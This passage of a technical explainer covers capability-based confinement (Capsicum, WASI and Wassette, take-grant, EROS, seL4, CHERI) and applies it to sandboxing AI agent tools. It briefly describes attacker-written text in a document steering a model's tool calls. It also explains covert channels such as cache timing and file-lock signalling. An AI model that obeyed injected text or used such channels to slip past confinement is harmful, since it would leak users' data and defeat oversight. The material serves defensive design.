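| The summary | 4, for `lease.md`: write, seek | `wasi:filesystem`, with an empty, writable directory |
| Network | None | None |

(Capsicum requires the seek right for an ordinary read because reading moves the position in the file. Its loader also needs descriptors for the program file and its libraries. A WASI program's language library may import clocks and environment variables too.)

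Under Capsicum, the harness should open the two files and start the tool already confined. If the tool opened them itself and then called `cap_enter`, any code that ran before the call would have all the lawyer's rights. That is acceptable for tcpdump, where the danger is a flaw rather than malicious code, but not for a tool from an unknown author.

Under WASI, the host could simply preopen the `contracts` and `summaries` folders, but the tool could then read every client's contract. The table avoids this by giving the tool a fresh directory with one copied file, and the host copies the summary back afterwards, much as Polaris did with spreadsheets. A developer who writes the tool from scratch can dispense with directories and define two imports for the job:

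```
world lease-tool {
    import read-contract: func() -> string;
    import save-summary: func(text: string);
    export handle: func(request: string) -> string;
}
```

In WASI, a world is the full list of what a component imports and exports. This world gives the tool the same powers as the two methods in the E-style version, provided the host implements `read-contract` to return only the lease.

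### Where the control stays coarse

A directory handle covers everything below the directory, including files added later. In *Enhancing the security of WebAssembly runtimes using Linux Security Modules*, Abbadini and Facchinetti replaced the runtime's directory checks with Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that can restrict access to individual files. This added about 1% to the running time in their preliminary tests.

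A host function has whatever power its author gives it. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes ToolPro, in which a language model writes a short program that calls a web service's tools, and the service runs that program in WebAssembly. The program has no ambient authority and can cause outside effects only through one host function, `CALL`, so the service can check each action in one place. The code behind `CALL`, not the WebAssembly sandbox, determines which records the program can change.

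The host's code belongs to the trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure would break the guarantee. *Comparing Security and Efficiency of WebAssembly and Linux Containers* (2024) gives the example of a runtime that mistakenly follows a symbolic link out of a granted directory, though the runtimes it examined didn't have this flaw. Permission to use a resource doesn't limit how much of it a program uses. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) showed that modules could exhaust a host's resources through the ordinary WASI interfaces.

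### WebAssembly tools for agents

Several projects now run agent tools this way. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents connect to tool programs called MCP servers. Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) presented a runtime that downloads WebAssembly components and offers them to agents as MCP tools. Each component starts without access to files or the network. A sample policy in Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* lets a tool read and write anything under a `workspace` folder, read one configuration file, and contact one named host.

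In Microsoft's demonstration, the user asks GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to summarise a blog post and gives its web address. Copilot then asks the user to let the download tool contact `opensource.microsoft.com`. The user has already designated the page, but the address reached the model as text and carried no authority, so the user has to approve access separately. With a file dialog that returned an open file, choosing the file would also grant access to it. Copilot's request also covers the whole site rather than the one page the user wanted.

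Wassette was still at an early stage in 2026. Gitpedia's *Wassette* lists a February release and reproduces the project description, which warns that the software is "not production ready yet". *Build MCP Servers with Wasmcp and Spin* (McDonald, 2025) describes a kit for assembling an MCP server from components in different languages. Developers can run the server on a laptop or in the cloud. Cloudflare runs WebAssembly, but *AWS Serverless Infrastructure from WebAssembly Components* (2026) reports that the major cloud providers don't yet support it directly.

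Most existing tools need something other than WASI. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan and Hao, 2026) presents a scanner for tools that leak sensitive data into an agent's prompt. The scanner runs portable tools under WASI, but it also has to work with unmodified MCP servers, which it drives through standard input and output. Tan and Hao recovered descriptions of 1,127 tools from 71 code repositories, 886 of which declared security-relevant functions.

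### Why conversion is expensive

*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) reports that more than seventy programming languages can compile to WebAssembly, so translating the instructions is seldom the main obstacle. The harder problem is that programs acquire resources throughout a run, often inside libraries whose workings the programmer never needed to know. The late host-name lookup in tcpdump is a typical example. Starting another program is also difficult under confinement, because Unix normally finds both the program and its libraries by path. Watson and colleagues found that the best way to discover what a program needed was often to run it and trace the failures, though this can miss anything the test run doesn't use. They called programmability the biggest problem with Capsicum and similar systems, because splitting a program into confined parts turns it into a small distributed system.

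Microsoft says developers would have to rewrite their current MCP server code as functions for WebAssembly components, and describes porting as the biggest barrier to adoption. It was exploring AI tools to port the code.

Some systems confine a program without changing its code. *CapExec* (2019) does this by running services under Capsicum and using helper programs to provide the resources listed in a configuration file. Someone still has to list those resources accurately.

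WASI's compatibility libraries instead let old code keep using path names, which they match to preopened directories. *WASI preopen ambiguity in POSIX-like runtimes can break path equivalence*, a bug report for Wasmtime, describes a host that supplies one directory under the name `/` and another under `/lib`. A program that opens `/lib/marker.txt` gets the file from the second directory. If it opens `/` and then looks up `lib/marker.txt` from there, it gets a different file, from the first directory. The host allowed access to both files, so the program hasn't escaped the sandbox, but a program that checks a file by one route and uses it by the other may have checked the wrong file.

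## Why can authority not grow beyond what was handed out?

A program in E, under Capsicum or in WASI starts with a limited set of references. This limit is useful only if the program can't use them to obtain references that nobody meant it to have. Non-amplification means that no sequence of steps can give a set of programs more authority than it received from outside. The proof for the object-capability model is short and shows what the guarantee depends on.

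### The reference graph

Draw each object as a point and each reference as an arrow, so that x → y means that x holds a reference to y. Numbers and text don't appear, because they give only information. Every object counts as holding a reference to itself. A running program can change the graph in three ways:

| Step | What x needs beforehand | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | x → y | The arrow x → y disappears |
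| Create | Nothing | A new object n appears, with x → n. It may start with n → z for any z that x holds |
| Introduce | x → y and x → z | The arrow y → z appears |

Creation covers both parenthood and endowment, and initial conditions are the graph at the start. Replies don't need a step of their own because each is a creation followed by introductions. In Miller's model, a caller gets an answer by creating a small object to receive it and sending a reference to that object with the request. The recipient answers by sending that object a message.

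### The proof

Suppose the objects fall into two groups, A and B, with no arrow from either group to the other. Then no arrow will appear between them, however many steps the program takes. We prove this by induction on the number of steps, counting each new object as a member of its creator's group.

Before the first step, no arrow crosses, by assumption. Now suppose that none crosses after k steps, and that an object x in A takes the next step. (The argument for B is the same.)

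- If x drops a reference, an arrow disappears and none appears.
- If x creates n, then n joins A and the arrow x → n stays inside A. Any other arrow from n points to something x holds, and x holds only members of A.
- If x introduces y to z, then x holds both, so both are in A and the new arrow y → z stays inside A.

So no arrow crosses after k + 1 steps either, which completes the induction.

The groups must be separate whichever way the arrows point, because a launcher with references into both could introduce them.

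*Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (Koepe, 2019) summarises a broader result by Maffeis and colleagues that when one object's action adds to another's authority, the addition can't exceed the acting object's own authority. Recent designs for agents use similar arguments. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) traces every executed tool call back to a grant by trusted code. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proves non-amplification by induction on an agent's actions, though its theorem limits effects and does not limit information flows.

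### Where the proof uses each assumption

The proof covers only three kinds of step, so it fails if a system allows a fourth, such as forging a pointer in C++. The creation case also depends on loader isolation, because otherwise a magic name could give new code an arrow that its creator never had.

The introduction case requires x to hold references to both y and z. Some descriptions of capabilities, including Lampson's, omit this condition, and Miller notes that the early capability system Cal-TSS didn't enforce it. Without this condition, x could send z to an object in the other group without holding a reference to that object.

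Shared global state breaks the starting assumption. A global variable that any code can change is, in effect, an object to which every other object holds a reference. The theorem is still true of such a program, but it is useless because no two groups start out separate.

The induction covers only references, so concluding that A can't affect B also requires assuming that every effect passes through a reference. Miller limits his claims to overt effects and sets aside covert channels, which carry information by means not intended for communication. For example, two programs on one processor might signal by slowing each other down, even if neither holds a reference to the other.

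The proof holds even if objects don't keep their state private. If x could copy references out of y's state, the copied arrows would still stay inside the group. Wrappers do need private state, because a caller could otherwise get the reference to the real file from a read-only wrapper.

### Counting what the lawyer's tool can reach

A useful tool is never fully isolated, so a reviewer has to work out which objects it can reach through its references. In this model, an object acts only when it receives a message. If the tool receives no more references from outside, then, by the same induction, it can affect only the objects found by following references from it, and any new objects created along the way.

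Suppose the lawyer has 40 contracts and 25 summaries, one of them the still empty `lease.md`. To keep the graph small, the tool holds the two files it needs directly, without the read-only and write-only wrappers:

```
launcher  → tool, contracts, summaries
contracts → lease.txt and 39 other contracts
summaries → lease.md and 24 other summaries
tool      → lease.txt, lease.md
```

If the launcher might do anything, it could send the tool both folders, giving it access to all 65 files. The reviewer therefore reads the launcher's code, confirms that it sends nothing more, and leaves the launcher out of the graph. The tool can then reach 2 files, assuming the files have no outgoing arrows. Java's `getParentFile()` would add an arrow from each file to its folder, so the tool could reach all 65 files and then the whole disk.

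Suppose the lease mentions other contracts, and the lawyer wants the summary to note which of them she has on file. If the launcher sends the tool a reference to `contracts`, that single introduction raises the number of files the tool can reach from 2 to 41 (all 40 contracts and the summary).

A more careful launcher would keep the folder and send a wrapper that only checks names:

```
def name_checker(folder):
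    return object:
        exists(name):  return folder.has(name)    # true or false
```

The arrows now run from the tool to the checker, from the checker to the folder, and from the folder to the 40 contracts. Following them still gives 41 files, even though the wrapper works, because the graph doesn't show what the wrapper's code does.

### Systems where no algorithm can give the answer

Following arrows gives a bound because the rules for adding them are simple and fixed. Other access-control systems have other rules. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether one algorithm could handle them all. They took Lampson's access matrix and added commands for changing it. Each command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if so, carries out a fixed list of operations. These can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy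 a subject or object. For example, an owner can share a file:

```
command confer_read(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
```

A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that didn't have it. Harrison and colleagues recommend deleting any trusted subjects before checking for safety, as with the launcher. Otherwise the matrix is trivially unsafe, because an owner can always give a right away.

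They proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system and every starting matrix. The proof turns a matrix into a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Such a machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, according to a fixed table of moves. Suppose the tape reads W, X, Y, Z, and the machine is in state q at the second cell. The matrix has one subject for each tape cell:

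| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s1** | W | own | | |
| **s2** | | X, q | own | |
| **s3** | | | Y | own |
| **s4** | | | | Z, end |

The symbols and states are names of rights. Each subject's right to itself records the symbol in its cell, and the `own` rights put the cells in order. Suppose a machine that reads X in state q must write Y, move left and enter state p. The matching command checks that s1 owns s2 and that s2 has the rights X and q to itself. It then replaces those two rights with Y and gives s1 the right p to itself. When the machine moves past the last cell, another command creates a new subject.

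The right that stands for a Turing machine's final state appears in the access matrix only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can decide whether an arbitrary matrix leaks that right.

Harrison and colleagues were careful to say that safety can sometimes be computed, although Miller and Shapiro complain that people often take the result to mean it never can. Harrison and colleagues compared the problem to ambiguity in grammars, which no algorithm can decide in general, although people can prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is unambiguous. However, they also showed that for some fixed sets of commands, no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix. A designer who picks rules carelessly may therefore end up with a system that nobody can fully analyse.

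Restricting the commands can make safety decidable, but deciding it remains hard. Without commands that create subjects or objects, the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, so the running time probably grows exponentially. If each command performs only one operation, the problem is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Tripunitara and Li traced a mistake in the original proof of this result to a faulty assumption and corrected it in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Systems limited to single-operation commands are also unrealistic, since one command can't both create a file and record its owner. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025) studies the safety question for a newer model, inspired by Tripunitara and Li's treatment.

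### A fast test for take-grant systems

Researchers developed the take-grant model in response to this negative result. It has one fixed set of rules, similar to those for object capabilities. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed that this is enough to make safety easy to decide. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out the rules. Each arrow has labels for rights, including `t` (take) and `g` (grant):

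| Rule | What x needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take | `t` on y, where y has a right on z | x gets y's right on z |
| Grant | `g` on y, and a right on z | y gets x's right on z |
| Create | Nothing | A new point appears, on which x has any rights it chooses |
| Remove | A right on y | x loses that right |

Granting corresponds to introduction. Taking has no counterpart in an object-capability language, where one object can't copy references out of another's private state.

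When every point is an active program, p can obtain a right on q exactly when some program s already has that right and a chain of arrows labelled `t` or `g` connects p to s. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter. In one of Snyder's examples, a has only the right to grant things to c, yet it obtains c's right on b:

```
a creates n, with t and g on it
a grants c the right g on n
c grants n its right on b
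a takes that right from n
```

This is much the same device as the reply in Miller's model.

An analyst can test for a leak just by searching the graph for a connecting chain. The search time grows in proportion to the number of objects plus the number of references, so a system with 100,000 objects and a million references takes on the order of a million steps. This is fast enough to run the test before each grant. The system can add the proposed reference to the graph, search again, and refuse the grant if it would connect an untrusted program to a protected file. The answer stays correct however many new objects programs create, because each new object starts out connected only to its creator.

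Some chains fail if they run through passive objects, which can't grant or take rights themselves. If two programs have only `g` on a shared mailbox, both can put rights in but neither can take any out. If one of them has `t` instead, it can take out whatever rights the other puts in. Snyder reports that a linear-time test covers these cases too.

The basic test assumes that every program cooperates in the leak. Snyder also analyses theft, where a program gets a right although no original owner grants it. Theft is possible only if the thief can obtain `t` on an owner. Object-capability languages have no `t` right, so a reference leaves an object only when that object's own code sends it. For leaks that need cooperation, Snyder shows how to find the smallest number of programs that must take part, which helps an analyst who considers one dishonest program likely but five working together far-fetched.

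### What the wrapper's code adds

None of this helps with the name checker. The take-grant test would treat it as one more program that might hand over the folder. The analyst needs Miller's tighter bound, BA, which takes known behaviour into account. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, defined it formally, along with the bound from the arrows alone. Koepe's restatement starts from three sets of states that a program might get into:

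- EW contains the states that the actual code can reach.
- BW contains the states reachable by any code that fits a description, B, of how certain objects behave.
- MW contains the states reachable by any code at all that follows the language's rules.

If the actual code fits B, then EW ⊆ BW ⊆ MW. In each state σ′, let CA(σ′, o) be the set of objects that object o has the power to alter. The behavioural bound on o's authority combines these sets over all the states in BW:

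BA(o) = ⋃ CA(σ′, o), for σ′ in BW

The bound counts only objects that exist at the start. Replacing BW with MW gives the bound that assumes nothing about anyone's code. Since BW is part of MW, knowing more about the code can shrink the bound but can't enlarge it.

For the name checker, the description B is a single line: `exists` returns true or false and does nothing else. In every state that fits this description, the tool has no way to read or change a contract other than the lease. These definitions count only objects that change, but an analyst worried about confidentiality can count reading in the same way, as the figures here do:

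| Situation | Files in reach, from the arrows alone | Files in reach, using the wrapper's code |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 2 |
| After the introduction to `contracts` | 41 | 41 |
| With the name checker instead | 41 | 2, plus yes-or-no answers about names |

The yes-or-no answers belong in the table because a file name can itself be a secret, for example if it mentions an unannounced merger.

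A designer can sometimes do without the tighter bound. If the tool had needed only one more contract, the launcher could have wrapped that file alone, and the count from the arrows would have been 3. The name checker can't work this way because it needs the whole folder.

Relying on arrows alone also misled researchers about what capabilities can do. Military systems often require that a program cleared for secret material can send data to one cleared for top secret, but not the reverse. Boebert argued in 1984 that a capability system can't enforce this. The lower program could send a capability up through the permitted channel, and the upper program could use it to send secrets back down. Miller and Shapiro answer with a data diode:

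```
value = 0
writer = object:
    write(n):  if n is an integer:  value = n
reader = object:
    read():    return value
```

The lower program gets `writer` and the upper program gets `reader`. Both objects share `value`, so a chain of arrows connects the two programs, and an analysis of the arrows alone cannot rule out Boebert's attack. The code prevents the attack because `write` accepts only integers and `reader` has no method for sending anything. Miller and Shapiro cite several later papers that repeated the impossibility claim, relying on Boebert's paper, although Boebert eventually called it an "offhand remark".

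The tighter bound holds only while the wrapper's code matches its description. If a new version of the name checker returned the file itself instead of true or false, the tool could reach other contracts even though nobody had changed what the launcher gave it. A reviewer who relies on a wrapper therefore has to reread its code after every update.

People who don't trust one another can also rely on different objects in the same graph and each work out a valid bound on authority. The diode's owner relies on the diode's code and treats both programs as hostile. Whoever wrote the lower program might put a caretaker between `writer` and a component that may have bugs, and rely on the caretaker without trusting the diode.

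Software can do some of this work. Miller describes SCOLL, a tool that extends take-grant analysis to account for the known behaviour of some objects. *Griotte* (2026) combines detailed proofs about known code with a general limit on what unknown code can do with the capabilities it receives.

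## What does it take to prove that a program is confined?

The induction on the reference graph proves a limit on which references a program can obtain, but the lawyer may care more about where her text goes. Suppose she buys a summariser from a company she knows nothing about. Her launcher can deny it access to every other contract, but the program has to read the lease, and the company might want a copy. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives data to a service in this way. The customer can use bad output as evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no trace. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A confined program can send information out only through channels that its user explicitly gave it.

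### How information gets out

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

| Channel | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The service writes the data to a file that its owner can read | The operating system controls every kind of storage it provides |
| Legitimate | The service encodes data in its bill, which its owner must see | The customer determines the bill |
| Covert | The service alternates between heavy and light use of the disk, and another program notices the slowdowns | The operating system makes the load follow a pattern the customer has set |

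Storage can be hard to recognise. Suppose the system won't let anyone write to a file while another program is reading it, and the summariser can only read a file that its maker can write. The summariser opens the file to send a 1 and closes it to send a 0. The maker's program tries to open the file for writing and treats a refusal as a 1. The two programs use two more files as clocks to stay in step. The system can prevent this by giving the reader a private copy whenever someone else wants to write, so that it never has to refuse the maker's program.

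Lampson used "covert" only for channels like the load on the disk. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in a wider, modern sense that includes hidden storage such as the file lock. It divides covert channels into timing channels, where the receiver has to measure time, and storage channels, where it does not. Overt channels are the ones the system openly provides, such as messages between objects.

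Lampson pointed out that, with a suitable code, a covert channel can carry a message reliably however small its effect on the machine, provided the effect isn't zero. At one bit per second, a 128-bit encryption key would leak in just over two minutes. Closing such a channel may mean slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little penalty, but that closing covert ones seems to reduce performance unreasonably.

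### Boebert's argument against capabilities

For years, many researchers took Boebert's attack, which the data diode blocks, as proof that capability systems couldn't even close the overt channels. His example has a lower and an upper program, and two segments of memory. The programs hold these capabilities:

| | Low segment | High segment |
|---|---|---|
| Lower program | read, write | write |
| Upper program | read | read, write |

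Nothing here lets the upper program write to the low segment. But the two programs can work together:

1. The lower program stores its capability to write to the low segment in that same segment.
2. The upper program reads the capability from there.
3. The upper program reads a secret from the high segment and writes it to the low one.

The attack works only if a program can send capabilities wherever it can send data. Miller and colleagues reply that in most capability systems, reading or writing a capability is a separate operation from reading or writing data and requires its own right. The designer can therefore let the upper program read data from the low segment but not capabilities, so step 2 fails. The system's basic rules then provide the same protection that the data diode provides with a few lines of code.

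Boebert's argument does hold where a capability is a long secret number, as in the operating system Amoeba, because any channel that carries data can also carry capabilities. Some later systems of this type prevent capabilities from leaking this way.

Karger left out that restriction when he wrote in 1988 that capability systems had "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". Eight pages later, he described how KeyKOS, an existing capability system, achieved confinement. A widely cited paper on Java security objected that two programs that can exchange references can share capabilities without the system's involvement. This is true, but a designer can avoid giving them a channel for exchanging references.

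### The EROS test

Miller and Shapiro compare a confined program to a pocket calculator bought from a manufacturer the customer doesn't trust. The customer may doubt its arithmetic, but can see that no wires come out of the box. In software, the customer gets the same assurance by accepting nothing but code from the manufacturer and supplying all the starting references herself. If the manufacturer instead offers a program that is already running, the customer can't tell what it is connected to.

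Most real programs also need some references from their developer, for example to a dictionary. EROS, a capability operating system and a successor to KeyKOS, therefore tests a program's initial capabilities before the program starts. Shapiro (2005), in *The EROS Constructor*, explains the procedure:

1. The developer's tools obtain an empty constructor, a trusted system component that will create copies of the program.
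2. They install in it the capabilities that each copy should start with.
3. They seal the constructor, after which nobody can add more.
4. Before starting a copy, the user's software checks whether the copy would have any capability to the outside world besides those the user supplies.
5. If not, the user supplies storage, processor time and any other capabilities, and the constructor starts the program.

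The check takes the same short time however large the program is. Each initial capability must be harmless or have the user's explicit approval. For the lawyer's summariser, the results might be:

| Capability installed by the company | Result |
|---|---|
| Deeply read-only access to a legal dictionary | Harmless |
| A constructor for a spelling checker that passes the same test | Harmless |
| Write access to a log in the company's folder | Needs approval |
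| A connection to the company's server | Needs approval |

As with read-only wrappers for folders, ordinary read-only access wouldn't be enough for the dictionary. EROS instead uses "weak" capabilities, which UNSW (2002) describes in lecture notes on operating systems. Any capability that a program fetches through a weak one becomes read-only and weak itself, so the restriction extends to everything the program can reach that way.

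The check also depends on the constructor being genuine, because an impostor could return a false answer. The user's account comes with a capability to a trusted service that can recognise genuine constructors. To fool the user, an attacker would have to replace that service and the constructor at the same time.

In 2000, Shapiro and Weber proved that the initial checks are enough in a model that covers EROS and a broad class of similar systems. In that model, a program that passes the checks can't send information out by an overt route that the user hasn't approved, whatever instructions it runs, so nobody has to inspect its code. But Sewell, Winwood and colleagues point out in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011) that the proof has no formal connection to the code of EROS. Shapiro reported in a message, *Re: confinement with endogenous verification* (2005), that his team had also used model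 checking, an automated search through a program's possible states, on the real code.

According to the same message, the EROS shell ran the test constantly, while most other programs ran it only before executing untrusted code. One check by the shell covered an entire program, including any programs started through the installed constructors. Nearly all EROS programs were confined whether or not anyone checked. Shapiro thought the main benefit was that programmers designed their software to pass the test, though he admitted that this was hard to measure.

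### What seL4 lets a program change

seL4 is a small capability-based kernel for which researchers have connected the proofs to the code itself. An earlier project, which took about 25 person-years, proved that the C code follows a precise specification. Sewell and colleagues then used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove two security theorems about seL4.

Both compare the system with a policy, a graph whose points are components and whose arrows carry rights such as read, write, send and grant. One component may contain thousands of kernel objects. If a call to the kernel takes the system from state s to state s′, the theorems are:

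- **Integrity:** every difference between s and s′ is one that the policy allows the calling component to cause.
- **Authority confinement:** if all the authority in s is within the policy, so is all the authority in s′.

Both theorems need the same condition, and the second shows that it holds again after each call, so both extend to any number of calls. The definitions and proofs came to 10,500 lines and took about ten person-months. Sewell and colleagues had twice tried to prove that seL4 follows the take-grant model directly. Both attempts stalled because one kernel call performs several take-grant steps, and the conditions for those steps can fail partway through the call.

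The theorems require a well-formed policy, in which the calling component can't have full control over another component. If one component can grant capabilities to another, the theorems treat the two as one component. This is a serious restriction for software whose programs pass capabilities to each other, as objects in E constantly do.

Sewell and colleagues give the example of a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks but must never let information flow between them. Its router is a full copy of Linux, which is too large to verify. A small manager program starts a fresh router for each connection and gives it access to only one network. Nobody has to read the router's code, because the theorems limit what it can do. The manager has access to both networks, and its policy isn't well-formed, so someone has to verify its code separately. An agent's harness would be in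 the manager's position if it handed out access to several clients' files.

### What seL4 lets a program learn

Integrity and authority confinement still allow a program to learn another component's secrets. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved a theorem about information flow, again for the C code, which had 8,830 lines. They divide the system into partitions, each with its own programs and memory, and write

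s ∼ₚ t

when partition p can see no difference between states s and t. Let S be the set of partitions that the policy allows to send information to p during the next n steps, whether directly or through others. The set includes p itself. The theorem is:

If s ∼_q t for the scheduler and every partition q in S, then s′ ∼ₚ t′ after n steps from each state.

Suppose the lawyer keeps her contracts in one partition and a web tool in another, and the policy lets information flow only from the web tool to the contracts. Suppose also that two runs start from states that differ only in the text of the lease. The contracts partition isn't in S for the web tool, so the web tool receives the same information in both runs, and nothing about the lease can have reached it.

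This proof was much larger than the one for integrity, at 27,756 lines and about 51 person-months. Almost half of the work went into making the kernel's specification more definite. In an example from Buckley and colleagues, a specification might require only that a random-number function return some integer. A function that returns a secret integer would meet that specification and leak the secret. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove from the specification every open choice whose outcome a program could see.

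The work also exposed a leak that the kernel's developers hadn't considered. seL4 destroys an object when someone deletes the last capability to it, so a partition that deletes its capability can tell whether another partition still has one. Murray and colleagues left the code alone and added a condition on how the system starts. An unreachable store must keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses between partitions, so that no partition ever deletes the last one.

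The other conditions are also strict:

- **Configuration:** the channels between partitions are fixed from the start. All interrupts except the timer's are off, so programs must keep checking their devices for new data.
- **Hardware:** the machine has one processor, which behaves as the model describes. Devices don't use direct memory access, which would let them read and write memory without going through the kernel.
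- **Other software:** the compiler, the start-up code and 450 lines of assembly are correct. Later proofs extended the kernel's functional correctness to the compiled binary.
- **Timing:** the theorem doesn't cover it. For example, a partition can delay the next one by making a kernel call just before its turn ends.

### Timing channels

Processor caches provide a faster channel than Lampson's disk. A spy program fills the cache with its own data, waits while another program runs, and then times how long it takes to read that data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used, so that program can leak a secret by choosing which parts to use. The spy needs no reference to the other program, and neither program breaks a rule about files or messages.

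The proposed defence, called time protection, gives each program its own part of any shared cache. Whenever the processor switches between programs, time protection resets the caches and other processor state that can't be divided. The reset must always take the same time, or its length would become a signal too. Mainstream Intel and Arm processors have some internal state that no instruction can reset. Researchers added a suitable instruction to an open-source processor, which required 0.4% more silicon.

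Buckley and colleagues proved that, with this defence, no information passes through the processor's hidden state if the hardware resets properly and every address a program might touch is always within its share of memory. Their proof uses the set of all these addresses because nobody can predict the exact sequence of memory accesses on a modern processor. As of 2023, they had not connected this result to the full seL4 proofs. The result covers one processor core and partitions with no permitted channels between them, a stricter policy than those in Murray and colleagues' theorem.

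### Untrusted code beside a trusted wrapper

Trusted and untrusted code in the same program often need to share objects, so they can't be completely separated. The first results about programming languages covered the simpler case where the two share nothing. Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly (2010) studied web pages that combine applications from different authors, and showed that a language with object-capability rules keeps the applications isolated if each starts with separate capabilities. They proved this for a subset of JavaScript based on Google's Caja. A larger subset that doesn't follow the object-capability model also passed a more general test for isolation, so the model is sufficient but not necessary.

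An advertisement on a web page, however, must be able to change its own part of the page. As with the name checker, knowing only what untrusted code can reach isn't enough to verify a typical wrapper. In 2016, Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens presented a method for such cases in a small language modelled on JavaScript. A programmer can state a rule for the shared data and prove that untrusted code can't break it through the references it has. The older limits on memory follow from their result.

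Swasey and colleagues' theorem about wrappers establishes robust safety, which means that trusted code's internal rules hold whatever other code runs beside it. Suppose the summariser may save only one version of its summary:

```
def write_once(file):
    used = false
    return object:
        save(text):
            if used:  fail "already saved"
            used = true
            file.write(text)
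```

This wrapper must write to the file at most once. An ordinary test would call `save` twice with ordinary strings and confirm that the second call fails. Robust safety requires this limit to hold even when `text` is an object written by an attacker. Suppose `file.write` sends that object a message to get its characters, and the object responds by calling `save` again. The second call fails because `used` is already true. If the programmer had swapped the last two lines, `used` would still be false at that point and the attacker could write twice.

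The programmer proves that `save` keeps the rule for any argument and that the wrapper shares only safe values. The theorem then shows that the rule holds against any attack, so she doesn't have to imagine each one.

Robust safety does not guarantee confinement. A summariser could copy a password into its one permitted summary without breaking the wrapper's rule. That rule applies to each run separately, but proving that no secret leaks requires comparing runs with different secrets, as Murray and colleagues do.

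### WebAssembly and capability hardware

Later work extended robust safety to languages used in practice. Iris-Wasm, from 2023, provides machine-checked rules for reasoning about programs in WebAssembly 1.0. A developer can verify one module in detail and then link it with unknown modules. If the verified module keeps its memory private, unknown code can affect the module only through its exported functions. This guarantee covers the core language but not WASI's file and network functions.

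Languages such as Rust protect memory by checking programs before they run. But Georges (2023) notes in *Designing and Proving Robust Safety of Efficient Capability Machine Programs* that the machine code compiled from these languages can't enforce the same guarantees. Capability hardware, such as the CHERI processor design from Cambridge, can enforce them. Each CHERI pointer is a capability with a fixed range of memory and a list of permissions, and the processor checks every use.

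Cerise is a machine-checked system for reasoning about programs on a simplified processor of this kind. Its central theorem, the universal contract, applies to any sequence of instructions, including an attacker's. If untrusted code starts with only safe capabilities, it cannot break the rules that the trusted code relies on. A recent extension adds attestation, which lets a program check which code is running in a protected area of memory before sending it secrets.

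Real processors are harder to reason about because they have many more instructions and special cases. *Verified security properties for the capability-enhanced CHERI-MIPS architecture* proves that capabilities isolate a component in one simple arrangement. The proof uses a full specification of the processor, detailed enough to boot an operating system. The proof covers instructions executed in a single sequence, not several processors working at once.

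Some recent kernels rely on the compiler instead of hardware checks. *safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2027) presents a capability kernel written in Rust that runs all its components in one address space. Using a kernel object in seL4 took 379 processor cycles on a Raspberry Pi, 139 of them to switch in and out of the kernel. Basic operations in safeL4 are 1.9 times as fast on average. But its trusted computing base includes Rust's compiler and core libraries, and code inside its isolated components must use only Rust's safe features. The proofs about seL4's C code don't apply to safeL4.

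### The theorems and their assumptions

| Theorem | Object proved | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| EROS confinement, Shapiro and Weber (2000) | A model of EROS and similar systems | The constructor is genuine and the kernel follows the model; overt channels only |
| Isolation, Maffeis and colleagues (2010) | Subsets of JavaScript | Applications start with separate capabilities |
| Integrity and authority confinement, Sewell and colleagues (2011) | seL4's C code | The policy is well-formed; the compiler, assembly code and hardware are correct |
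| Information flow, Murray and colleagues (2013) | seL4's C code | As for integrity, with fixed channels, one processor, no direct memory access and only timer interrupts; timing excluded |
| Rules for shared data, Devriese and colleagues (2016) | A small language modelled on JavaScript | Untrusted code gets only references that respect the rule |
| Robust safety, Swasey and colleagues (2017) | A small model language | Trusted code shares only safe values |
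| Time protection, Buckley and colleagues (2023) | An abstract model of a kernel | One core, complete isolation and hardware that can reset its state |
| Robust safety, Iris-Wasm (2023) | WebAssembly 1.0 | The trusted module is verified and keeps its memory private |
| Universal contract, Cerise | A simplified capability processor | Untrusted code starts with only safe capabilities |
| Isolation of one component, CHERI-MIPS | A full processor specification | One simple arrangement, with instructions in sequence; the chip matches the specification |

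## Can a language model that only writes text hold an unforgeable reference?

The guarantees so far apply to programs that hold references and can't forge new ones. A language model only reads and writes text, and an attacker may have written some of the text it reads. If a tool sends email to any address it receives, the model can pass it an address from the annex to a lease just as it can pass one from the lawyer's request.

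A language model can still use capabilities if the harness keeps a table for it, as the Unix kernel does for a program's file descriptors. The model can write any number, but the harness refuses numbers that have no entry in the table. Jonathan Shapiro makes a related point in *Comparing capability systems*, a mailing-list thread started by Karp (2026). An attacker who copies the bits of a KeyKOS capability gains nothing, because no operation turns data back into a capability.

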